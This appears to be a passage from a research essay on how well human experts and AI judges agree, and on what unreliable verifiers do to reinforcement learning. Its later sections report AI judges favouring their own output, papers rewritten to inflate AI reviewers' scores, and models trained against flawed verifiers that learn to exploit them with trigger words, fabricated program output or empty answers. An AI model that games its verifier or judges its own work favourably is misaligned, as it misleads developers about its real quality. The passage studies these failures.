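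In the Norwegian grant data, correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers barely reduced disagreement, so differences in how reviewers use the scale seem to matter little. Hesselberg and colleagues also examined why reviewers disagreed more in some cases than in others. Stable differences between reviewers explained 3.1% of this variation, differences between applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% remained unexplained. They attribute most disagreement to how reviewers interpret and weigh the criteria for a particular application. Their data can't confirm this, because misread applications would also add to the unexplained variation. Diederich's five schools of essay readers are more direct evidence that judges weigh criteria differently.

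### Co-authors who disagree about their own papers

Co-authors know their papers well, so they are less likely than reviewers to disagree because one of them missed something. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution, without discussing their answers. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers and neither declared a tie, they disagreed 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time.

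Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that each paper has a "true quality", since its authors would be the people most likely to know it. But the result is also what one would expect if papers had a true quality that authors judge imperfectly. Suppose one paper in each pair is better and co-authors make independent mistakes. By the earlier formula for turning agreement into accuracy, 68% agreement means each author picks the better paper 80% of the time. The conference's decisions would then have to be right about 77% of the time to disagree with authors as often as they did. Both would be good results for papers that may be close in quality.

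Authors also may not know their papers' value as well as the argument assumes. In about half of the answers to a later survey, authors reported that the reviews had changed their opinion of their own paper. Even for papers that the conference went on to reject, authors reported a more favourable opinion in more than 30% of answers. The response rate was only 12.3%, so these authors may not have been typical.

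The first survey also suggests that some authors think reviewers' standards differ from their own. When authors ranked one paper above another and estimated different chances of acceptance for them, they gave the higher-ranked paper the lower chance in 7.4% of comparisons.

### When one rater has two right answers

A single person can also think more than one answer is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows how it can mislead developers choosing an AI judge. Developers usually ask several people to rate each item, combine the ratings into one "gold label", and count how often the AI judge matches it. Most rating forms allow only one answer (forced choice), so a rater who would accept two has to leave one out, and the developer never learns that the rater would have accepted both.

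Suppose ten people rate two online comments as toxic or not toxic. Some think only one answer is reasonable, while others would accept either but say "not toxic" when forced to choose.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Say "toxic" when forced to choose | Select "toxic" when allowed to select all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Comment 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

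The forced choices are the same for both comments, so both get the gold label "not toxic". But seven people think "toxic" reasonably describes the first comment, and only two think it reasonably describes the second.

Two AI judges could rate these comments differently. Judge A accepts only "not toxic" for both. Judge B also accepts only "not toxic" for the second comment but, like half of the people, accepts either answer for the first. When forced to choose one answer for the first, Judge B picks "toxic". Judge A matches both gold labels and Judge B matches one, so a developer would choose Judge A.

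If the website's policy is to hide any comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic, that is the wrong choice. The site should hide the first comment and keep the second. Judge B's forced answers lead to the right decision on both comments, and Judge A's on only one.

Letting people and AI judges select every reasonable answer would reveal the difference. For each comment, the developer can score each answer 1 if the judge selected it and 0 if not, subtract the share of people who selected it, and add up the squared differences. Judge A's error on the first comment is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.53, and Judge B's is (1 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.13. Both have an error of 0.08 on the second comment, so Judge B has the lower total error.

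In general, three things determine the forced choices that a developer sees:

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would accept each combination of answers, E describes how often raters make mistakes, and F describes how they choose when they would accept more than one answer. Many values of θ can produce the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices won't reveal which value is correct.

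### How often forced choices select the wrong judge

In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing AI judges. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using "select all" ratings, where raters can pick every answer they consider reasonable.

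A case study in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much can depend on information that forced choices leave out. It used five language models, since superseded, to rate the toxicity of comments from a public dataset. Each human rater had given a comment only one rating, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. The table shows how often two of the models would have agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment.

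| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Selecting the model by simple agreement with the forced choices always led to Claude. If the true share were 30%, Claude would be about a third worse than Mistral. If it were zero, Mistral would be a very poor choice. Mistral's perfect score in the last row may not reflect good judgment, because if the assumption put every comment over the threshold for blocking, a model that called every comment toxic would get the same score. The case study is therefore better evidence that the missing ratings matter than that Mistral is a good judge.

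Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew what each rater really thought. Raters' mistakes often distorted the choice of AI judge less than making raters pick a single answer did. Mistakes in the human ratings tend to affect every AI judge's score similarly, but AI judges and people may resolve ambiguous cases differently. This result might not hold if some AI judges shared the raters' mistakes, because those judges would gain an unfair advantage.

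The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or "tie" when raters compare two answers. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. A developer who already has a large set of forced choices can ask people to rate a small sample with and without the option, then use the results to estimate what is missing from the rest.

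### One standard or many?

David Hume made the classic case for a common standard in the essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says the wine is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other agrees that it is good but tastes iron instead. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Each man had noticed something real that the other had missed, but a majority vote would have rejected both observations.

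Most works of art offer no physical proof of whose judgment is right, so Hume looks for good judges. They have good sense, notice fine details, have had plenty of practice, compare many works and put aside their prejudices. When such judges agree, their shared verdict is the standard. Hume doesn't think this settles every disagreement, because people also differ in temperament and in the customs they grew up with. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

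If better judges get closer to a common standard, they should also agree more, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the Norwegian data, specialists disagreed more than other reviewers. Reviewers whose role required them to study an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, and disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that time and effort reduce disagreement more reliably than specialist knowledge does. Judges who agree more also aren't necessarily closer to the truth, since physicists once agreed that the aether existed and were wrong.

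The opposite view is that two people can reasonably want different things from the same piece of work. On this view, a verifier should predict the distribution of judgments instead of a single score. Suppose ten reviewers all give one proposal 6 out of 10, while another gets five 3s and five 9s. Both average 6, but a funder hoping for a breakthrough might prefer the second. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) builds on this idea with a model that predicts how individual raters would label an item. Developers then choose which kinds of people make up the "jury", so they have to decide openly whose judgment should count.

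In the Norwegian data, reviewers in the humanities disagreed more than reviewers in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement. One might expect a much larger gap if plural standards caused most disagreement. Nearly all the evidence for this comparison comes from one funder, so the gap may be different elsewhere.

The ceiling means something different under each view. In the essay example, a verifier that gives each essay one perfect score can correlate at most 0.58 with a single expert's marks. Suppose again that half of the residual is pattern noise, each expert's stable reactions to particular essays. A verifier that was given the expert's identity could predict both the expert's severity and those reactions, so its correlation with the marks could reach √((34 + 16 + 25)/100), or 0.87.

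If there is a single standard of quality, those reactions are mostly errors, so there is no reason to train a verifier to predict them, and the 0.58 limits only the result of comparing a verifier with one expert. But if there are several valid standards, many of those reactions are worth predicting, and the 0.58 shows how much a verifier loses by giving everyone the same score.

Reviewers' use of different standards doesn't make an unstable decision fair to the person it affects. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a funding process is unreliable if a different set of reviewers would probably reverse the decision, even when the reviewers have good reasons to disagree.

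Predicting the distribution of judges' opinions is also the wrong approach when the judges have missed something. The BMJ's reviewers missed most of the planted errors, so a verifier that accurately predicted their reviews would miss most of them too. For a medical trial, a verifier would be more useful if it checked whether the randomisation was biased, then separately predicted how many reviewers would consider the research question important.

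## How well do experts and AI judges agree about AI output?

Language models now produce spreadsheets, research ideas and reviews of scientific papers. Developers can ask professionals to judge this work, but the professionals' reliability limits how much developers can learn about the models. Expert time is also expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead.

### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and several competitors on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, asking for things like slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. The 220 tasks in the public set took a professional almost seven hours each on average. Other people from the same occupation then read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and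 some by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour.

Two experts comparing the same pieces of work in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If one piece is always better and experts make independent mistakes, each expert is right about 82% of the time. This estimate is approximate because experts could also call a tie. The ten AI safety researchers who compared research proposals agreed much less often, on 53% of pairs. The GDPval choice is probably easier because the request spells out what the client wants and the experts see the finished product.

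OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If the experts are right 82% of the time, the grader is right about 75% of the time, which is about eight points less accurate than one expert. Patwardhan and colleagues report a smaller gap of 5% because they compare the grader's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

The experts may also have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok's answers occasionally included its name. If experts liked the same model's style, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

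Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In most of the others, the expert considered it usable but weaker, while in about 3% the expert considered it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Win rates don't show how serious a failure was, because they count every loss equally.

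### Marking models against a staff standard

Other benchmarks use rubrics instead of comparisons. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, and PRBench, Scale AI's test of legal and financial work, both score answers against criteria written by professionals. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results with a rubric. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when held to the standards Epoch expects of people.

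Epoch graded six newer models by hand in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hand grading may have picked up a difference in quality that those benchmarks miss, but the tasks and standards all came from one organisation.

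The models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch considered better. This is a serious weakness in an AI judge, because developers often have a model write several drafts and then ask it, or a closely related model, to choose the best one. The evidence shows only that Epoch's staff and the models disagreed about which work was better, but the models were judging their own work, which is a good reason to trust the staff more.

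### Scientists rate human and AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews one criticism at a time. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original reviews, and each paper's authors had posted the manuscript online before review, so AI models could review the same versions as the human reviewers. The models could open the supplementary files, read the code and search the web except for the publishers' sites. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

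The scientists judged reviews of papers from their own subfields. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if the rating was above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues called a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

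| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance (0–2) | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer but raised more significant problems. GPT-5.2 made more fully positive criticisms than that reviewer by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer.

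The limit of five criticisms may have helped the models, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A reviewer who can make only five points will leave out typos, whereas the human reviewers made 8.8 points on average and had no reason to hold back minor ones. In total, the top-rated humans made about twice as many fully positive criticisms as GPT-5.2. The humans had an advantage too, because the scientists chose the "top-rated" reviewer after seeing how all the reviews turned out. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they considered GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

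The scientists' most common complaint was that a model had misjudged what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, and the scientist replied that CERN keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. An outsider could reasonably agree with that criticism. Other errors were less debatable. Claude wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias, but the scientist pointed to the eight lines that described the correction.

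The models were better at tedious checks. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they don't do this regularly because it takes so long.

### Did the scientists agree with each other?

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently.

| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
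| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

As with other lopsided data, agreement is high but kappa is low because most verdicts were positive. If both scientists accepted the same share of criticisms as correct, the first row implies that each accepted about 89%. Each would then agree with 92% of the other's "correct" verdicts but only 36% of the other's "incorrect" verdicts.

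A single verdict of "incorrect" is therefore weak evidence that a criticism is wrong. The comparison between human and AI reviewers is more dependable because it averages hundreds of verdicts, and random mistakes would tend to make the reviewers look more alike. But prejudice against AI reviewers could create a false gap. The scientists could probably recognize the AI reviews by their fixed format, which included quotations from the paper.

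Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the scientists as raters. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But a program that called every criticism correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time, so this figure doesn't show that Claude could recognise a mistaken criticism.

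The AI ratings also seem to have been more generous than the scientists' ratings. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from 78 papers in which an AI model does the rating, and 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms counted as fully positive, compared with 60% when scientists did the rating. The slightly different set of papers is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. Claude Opus 4.5's share rose from 53% to 75%, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's rose only from 50% to 53%, so a developer couldn't correct for the generosity by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

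### AI reviews at a real conference

At AAAI-26, an AI conference, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers under full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase.

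Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were rated better than the human ones on six of nine questions. Their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for making technical errors, by 0.22. 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

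Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their opinion of the paper.

The survey is good evidence that people found the AI reviews helpful, but much weaker evidence that the reviews were right. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors liked the AI reviews most, perhaps partly because only the human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers and found that their system caught more of them than a simpler AI reviewer, but that comparison did not include human reviewers.

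### Judging research ideas

AI judges have agreed less with experts about research ideas, where there is less to check. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had AI models generate hypotheses from the questions in scientists' own papers, then collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from those scientists. No AI judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

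Noise in the scientists' own ratings explains some of this disagreement. If one scientist's rating is as reliable as one journal reviewer's, an AI judge that correlates with it at 0.35 would correlate with the hypotheses' actual quality at 0.60. However, the AI judges also erred by giving nearly everything a score in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their scores by just 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

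Bao and colleagues found that training a model on scientists' preferences between pairs of hypotheses considerably improved its agreement with them. The biology version picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time, while the best general-purpose reward models were near chance. Bao and colleagues point out that conference reviewers agree with each other on only 61% of pairs of papers, but this comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging different work on a different question.

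### Does an AI judge agree with itself?

A developer can measure an AI judge's occasion noise by running it again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts. In one test, the judge read two conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, while random answers would do so 11% of the time. These models are well behind the best ones available now, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer judges.

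Language models normally pick each word partly at random. Turning this off makes an AI judge's verdicts repeatable, but it didn't make them more accurate. The next table shows how well the models could tell whether a summary was consistent with its source, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
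| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off an AI judge's randomness hides its inconsistency, just as asking a wine judge for only one score would. Taking a majority vote of three runs removed some of the noise and gained one to three points, but most of the errors remained because a model tends to repeat them.

Trivial changes to the prompt can also affect an AI judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos and line breaks to prompts or swapped words for synonyms. For each version, they estimated how much quality differed among works with the same score, and they considered it acceptable if this estimate varied by less than 10% between versions. When GPT-4o judged summaries, the estimate varied by 5% for relevance but 29% for coherence. Bao and colleagues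 likewise found that AI judges could change which of two hypotheses they preferred when the question was reworded without changing its meaning.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI models score 150 items. The ICC between the students' average scores and the models' was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on a 0–100 scale, and 0.805 on a 0–10 scale. The best scale also varied between tasks, each of which had only 25 items, so this is weak evidence for always using 0–5. The task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings but 0.517 for judging answers to open-ended questions.

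### Raising a score by rewriting

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an author could get a better AI review without doing more science. They gave a language model each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers then scored the new versions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

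The rewritten papers used cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust" more often, but they included no new experiments. A clearer paper might deserve a slightly higher score. But some of the edits added interpretations that the results didn't support, which should have lowered the score.

Adding more AI reviewers would not have solved the problem, because scores tended to rise with all three reviewing models. Human reviewers share weaknesses too, such as a preference for positive results, but an author can't test a paper on them hundreds of times before submitting it, the way a model can test its output on an AI judge during training.

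### What a panel of AI reviewers adds

The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study often made the same criticisms. The researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, and 21% of the pairs made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

The number of points per review explains part of this gap. If two reviewers each make four points, and no point matches more than one other, at most four of the 16 possible pairs can match, or 25%. With nine points each, the maximum is nine of 81 pairs, or 11%. The AI reviewers typically made about four points and the humans about nine, so the AI reviewers reached roughly 84% of their maximum and the humans 27%. Relative to these maximums, the difference is about threefold instead of sevenfold.

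Overlap isn't a problem if the reviewers all notice the same real flaw, but AI reviewers also agree with each other in ways that human judgment doesn't support. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Scores from two human reviewers at recent ICLR conferences correlated at about 0.2, so an editor who looked only at agreement would conclude that the AI reviewers were much more reliable than the human ones.

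A calculation shows how little a larger AI panel might add. Suppose the aim is to predict the average opinion of all possible human reviewers. If one human reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, that person's score correlates with the average opinion at √0.2, or 0.447. If an AI reviewer's score correlates at 0.15 with one human's, it correlates with the average human opinion at 0.15/0.447, or 0.335. The average of k AI reviewers then correlates with human opinion at

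0.335 × √(k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1)))

| Number of reviewers | Human panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

On these assumptions, an AI panel of unlimited size would predict human opinion only slightly better than one human reviewer, and less well than three. The comparison favours people because it treats whatever human reviewers have in common as correct. If the AI reviewers agree with each other because they notice real problems that people miss, their low correlation with human scores would count in their favour. The correlations alone can't show whether that is why they agree.

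Several signs suggest that shared bias is at least part of it. The AI reviewers gave much higher scores than people did, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. Rewriting papers raised their scores across models. In Bao and colleagues' study, two AI judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, one by 7.30 to 6.20 and the other by 6.67 to 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support that preference. In the tests described earlier, where the right answers were known, nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that they were worth only about two independent judges.

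Baumann and colleagues also report that average human scores predicted ICLR's acceptance decisions better than average AI scores did. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time and the AI scores 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the decisions had read the human scores.

AI judges don't always agree with each other, either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the average score of the six models had a reliability of 0.63 for open-ended answers and 0.57 for summaries, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for the average score of the 12 students. After adjustment for panel size, a single model had a reliability of about 0.2 on both tasks, and a single student 0.4 to 0.5. One of the models was small and fairly weak, and the reliability measure, a version of the intraclass correlation,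 also counts it as disagreement when one judge scores more harshly than another. A developer therefore has to measure how much a particular set of judges agrees on a particular task.

A journal can avoid most of the repetition by adding only one AI reviewer to a human panel. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

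## What does an unreliable verifier do to reinforcement learning?

A journal with an unreliable reviewer publishes some weak papers and rejects some good ones. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's decisions also affect what the model writes later. Some of the verifier's mistakes cancel out over thousands of answers, but others teach the model to repeat whatever caused them.

### Random errors

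Suppose a verifier passes a bad answer with probability α (the false-positive rate) and fails a good one with probability β (the false-negative rate), regardless of anything else in the answer. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, good answers earn 1 − β on average and bad ones earn α. The gap between them is

(1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

With a perfect verifier the gap is 1, so random mistakes shrink it by the factor 1 − α − β.

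In the earlier example of sixteen solutions, each of the four correct ones was 0.75 above the average reward and each wrong one was 0.25 below it. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, those distances shrink on average to 0.525 and 0.175, which is 0.7 times their original size. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but less strongly. If this factor is zero, good and bad answers get the same average reward and the model learns nothing useful. If it is negative, bad answers get more reward on average and training makes the model worse.

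*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its factor was 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its factor was 0.50.

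Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how training should proceed under such errors. If p is the share of a model's answers to a question that are bad, then

rate of change of p = −η × (1 − α − β)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the factor is positive, p keeps falling towards zero, so noise affects how long learning takes but not where it ends. The exception is a question the model never gets right, because training then has no good answers to reinforce. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative.

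For a judge who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the factor is 2p − 1, where p is now the judge's accuracy. An expert who is right 85% of the time has a factor of 0.7. The AI safety researchers who compared research proposals, with an estimated accuracy of 62%, have a factor of 0.24. If their mistakes were random, their judgments could still train a model, but detecting a given difference in quality would take roughly 17 times (1/0.24²) as many judgments as with a perfect judge.

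Models vary in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, partly because training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data. The type of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with a factor of 0.3, a coding model scored 20.8% without noise, 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives, and 14.6% when most were false positives.

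The evidence for tolerance also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, so its training data probably included many of them. A good score after noisy training therefore doesn't always show that the model learned from its rewards.

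### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Now suppose a verifier is perfect except that it passes every answer containing the word "Certainly". At first, 20% of the model's answers are correct and 1% contain the word. The false-positive rate is 0.01 and the factor is 0.99, so the verifier looks almost perfect. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while other answers average 0.2, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, every answer passes and the factor is zero, whereas with random errors the false-positive rate would have stayed at 1%.

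In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect verifier, the models went from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%. The researchers then introduced one type of verifier error at a time.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
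| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly correct | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. The two words had such different effects because the models followed "Certainly" with ordinary working, most of it correct, but used "python" by writing something that looked like a program and making up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one made-up output was −33.0534; the correct result is 79.637.

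The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the final result. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low. In another, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones, but the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

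Researchers planted those errors, but AI judges have similar weaknesses of their own. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers opening with a stock phrase. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the models learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

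Some systematic errors do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that gaps in a published set of coding tests raised a model's training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems, and that the model did not exploit the gaps more as training went on. A wrong program that passes one task's incomplete tests will probably fail the next task's tests, so the model has no general trick to learn.

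The review also describes an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If good and bad answers were equally common and the mistakes were random, an 81% accurate judge would have a factor of 0.62, and the model should have improved. The judges' mistakes were therefore probably not random.

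Training on many verdicts is much like using the unlimited panel of essay judges described earlier, so raters' shared biases are more dangerous to a model's training than their disagreements.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

A developer can also use a verifier without training the model further. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. If the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, a perfect verifier choosing from 16 answers picks one that is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier whose scores correlate with quality at 0.58, the √r ceiling for one expert's marks in the essay example, picks one that is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean (0.58 × 1.77). A perfect verifier would do as well with only four answers.

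The table shows the average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Verifier | Correlation with quality | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.04 |
| Average of three experts | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| One expert | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| One expert, with a shared preference for length | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
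| Unlimited experts, with the same preference | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 2.55 |

The winner's score overstates its quality. On the 100-point essay scale, the highest-marked of 16 essays would score about 17.7 points above average with an expert marker, but its true quality would be only 6.0 points above average.

The last two rows show a drawback of removing noise. If the experts' shared preference rises steadily with length, one expert's choice from 16 essays will be 0.56 standard deviations longer than average, and the unlimited panel's choice will be 0.96 standard deviations longer. The panel picks better essays than the single expert, but it also selects more strongly for length.

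These figures assume that the answers vary in quality as much as the essays did. Sixteen drafts from one model may be more alike, which would make it harder for an expert to find the best one. But an expert who marks all sixteen is equally harsh on each, which would raise the 1.03 to 1.12.

### When a larger search gives worse results

In the table, choosing from more answers always helps, but with over-optimisation it eventually stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one reward model's scores as the true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate that model. When they optimised answers against an imitation, the true score rose and then fell, even though the imitation's score kept rising.

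Noise that follows a bell curve and is unrelated to quality cannot explain that fall. Gao and colleagues show that, with such noise, a fixed share of any increase in score would be a real increase in quality. In the essay example that share is 34%, so higher-scoring answers would always be better on average.

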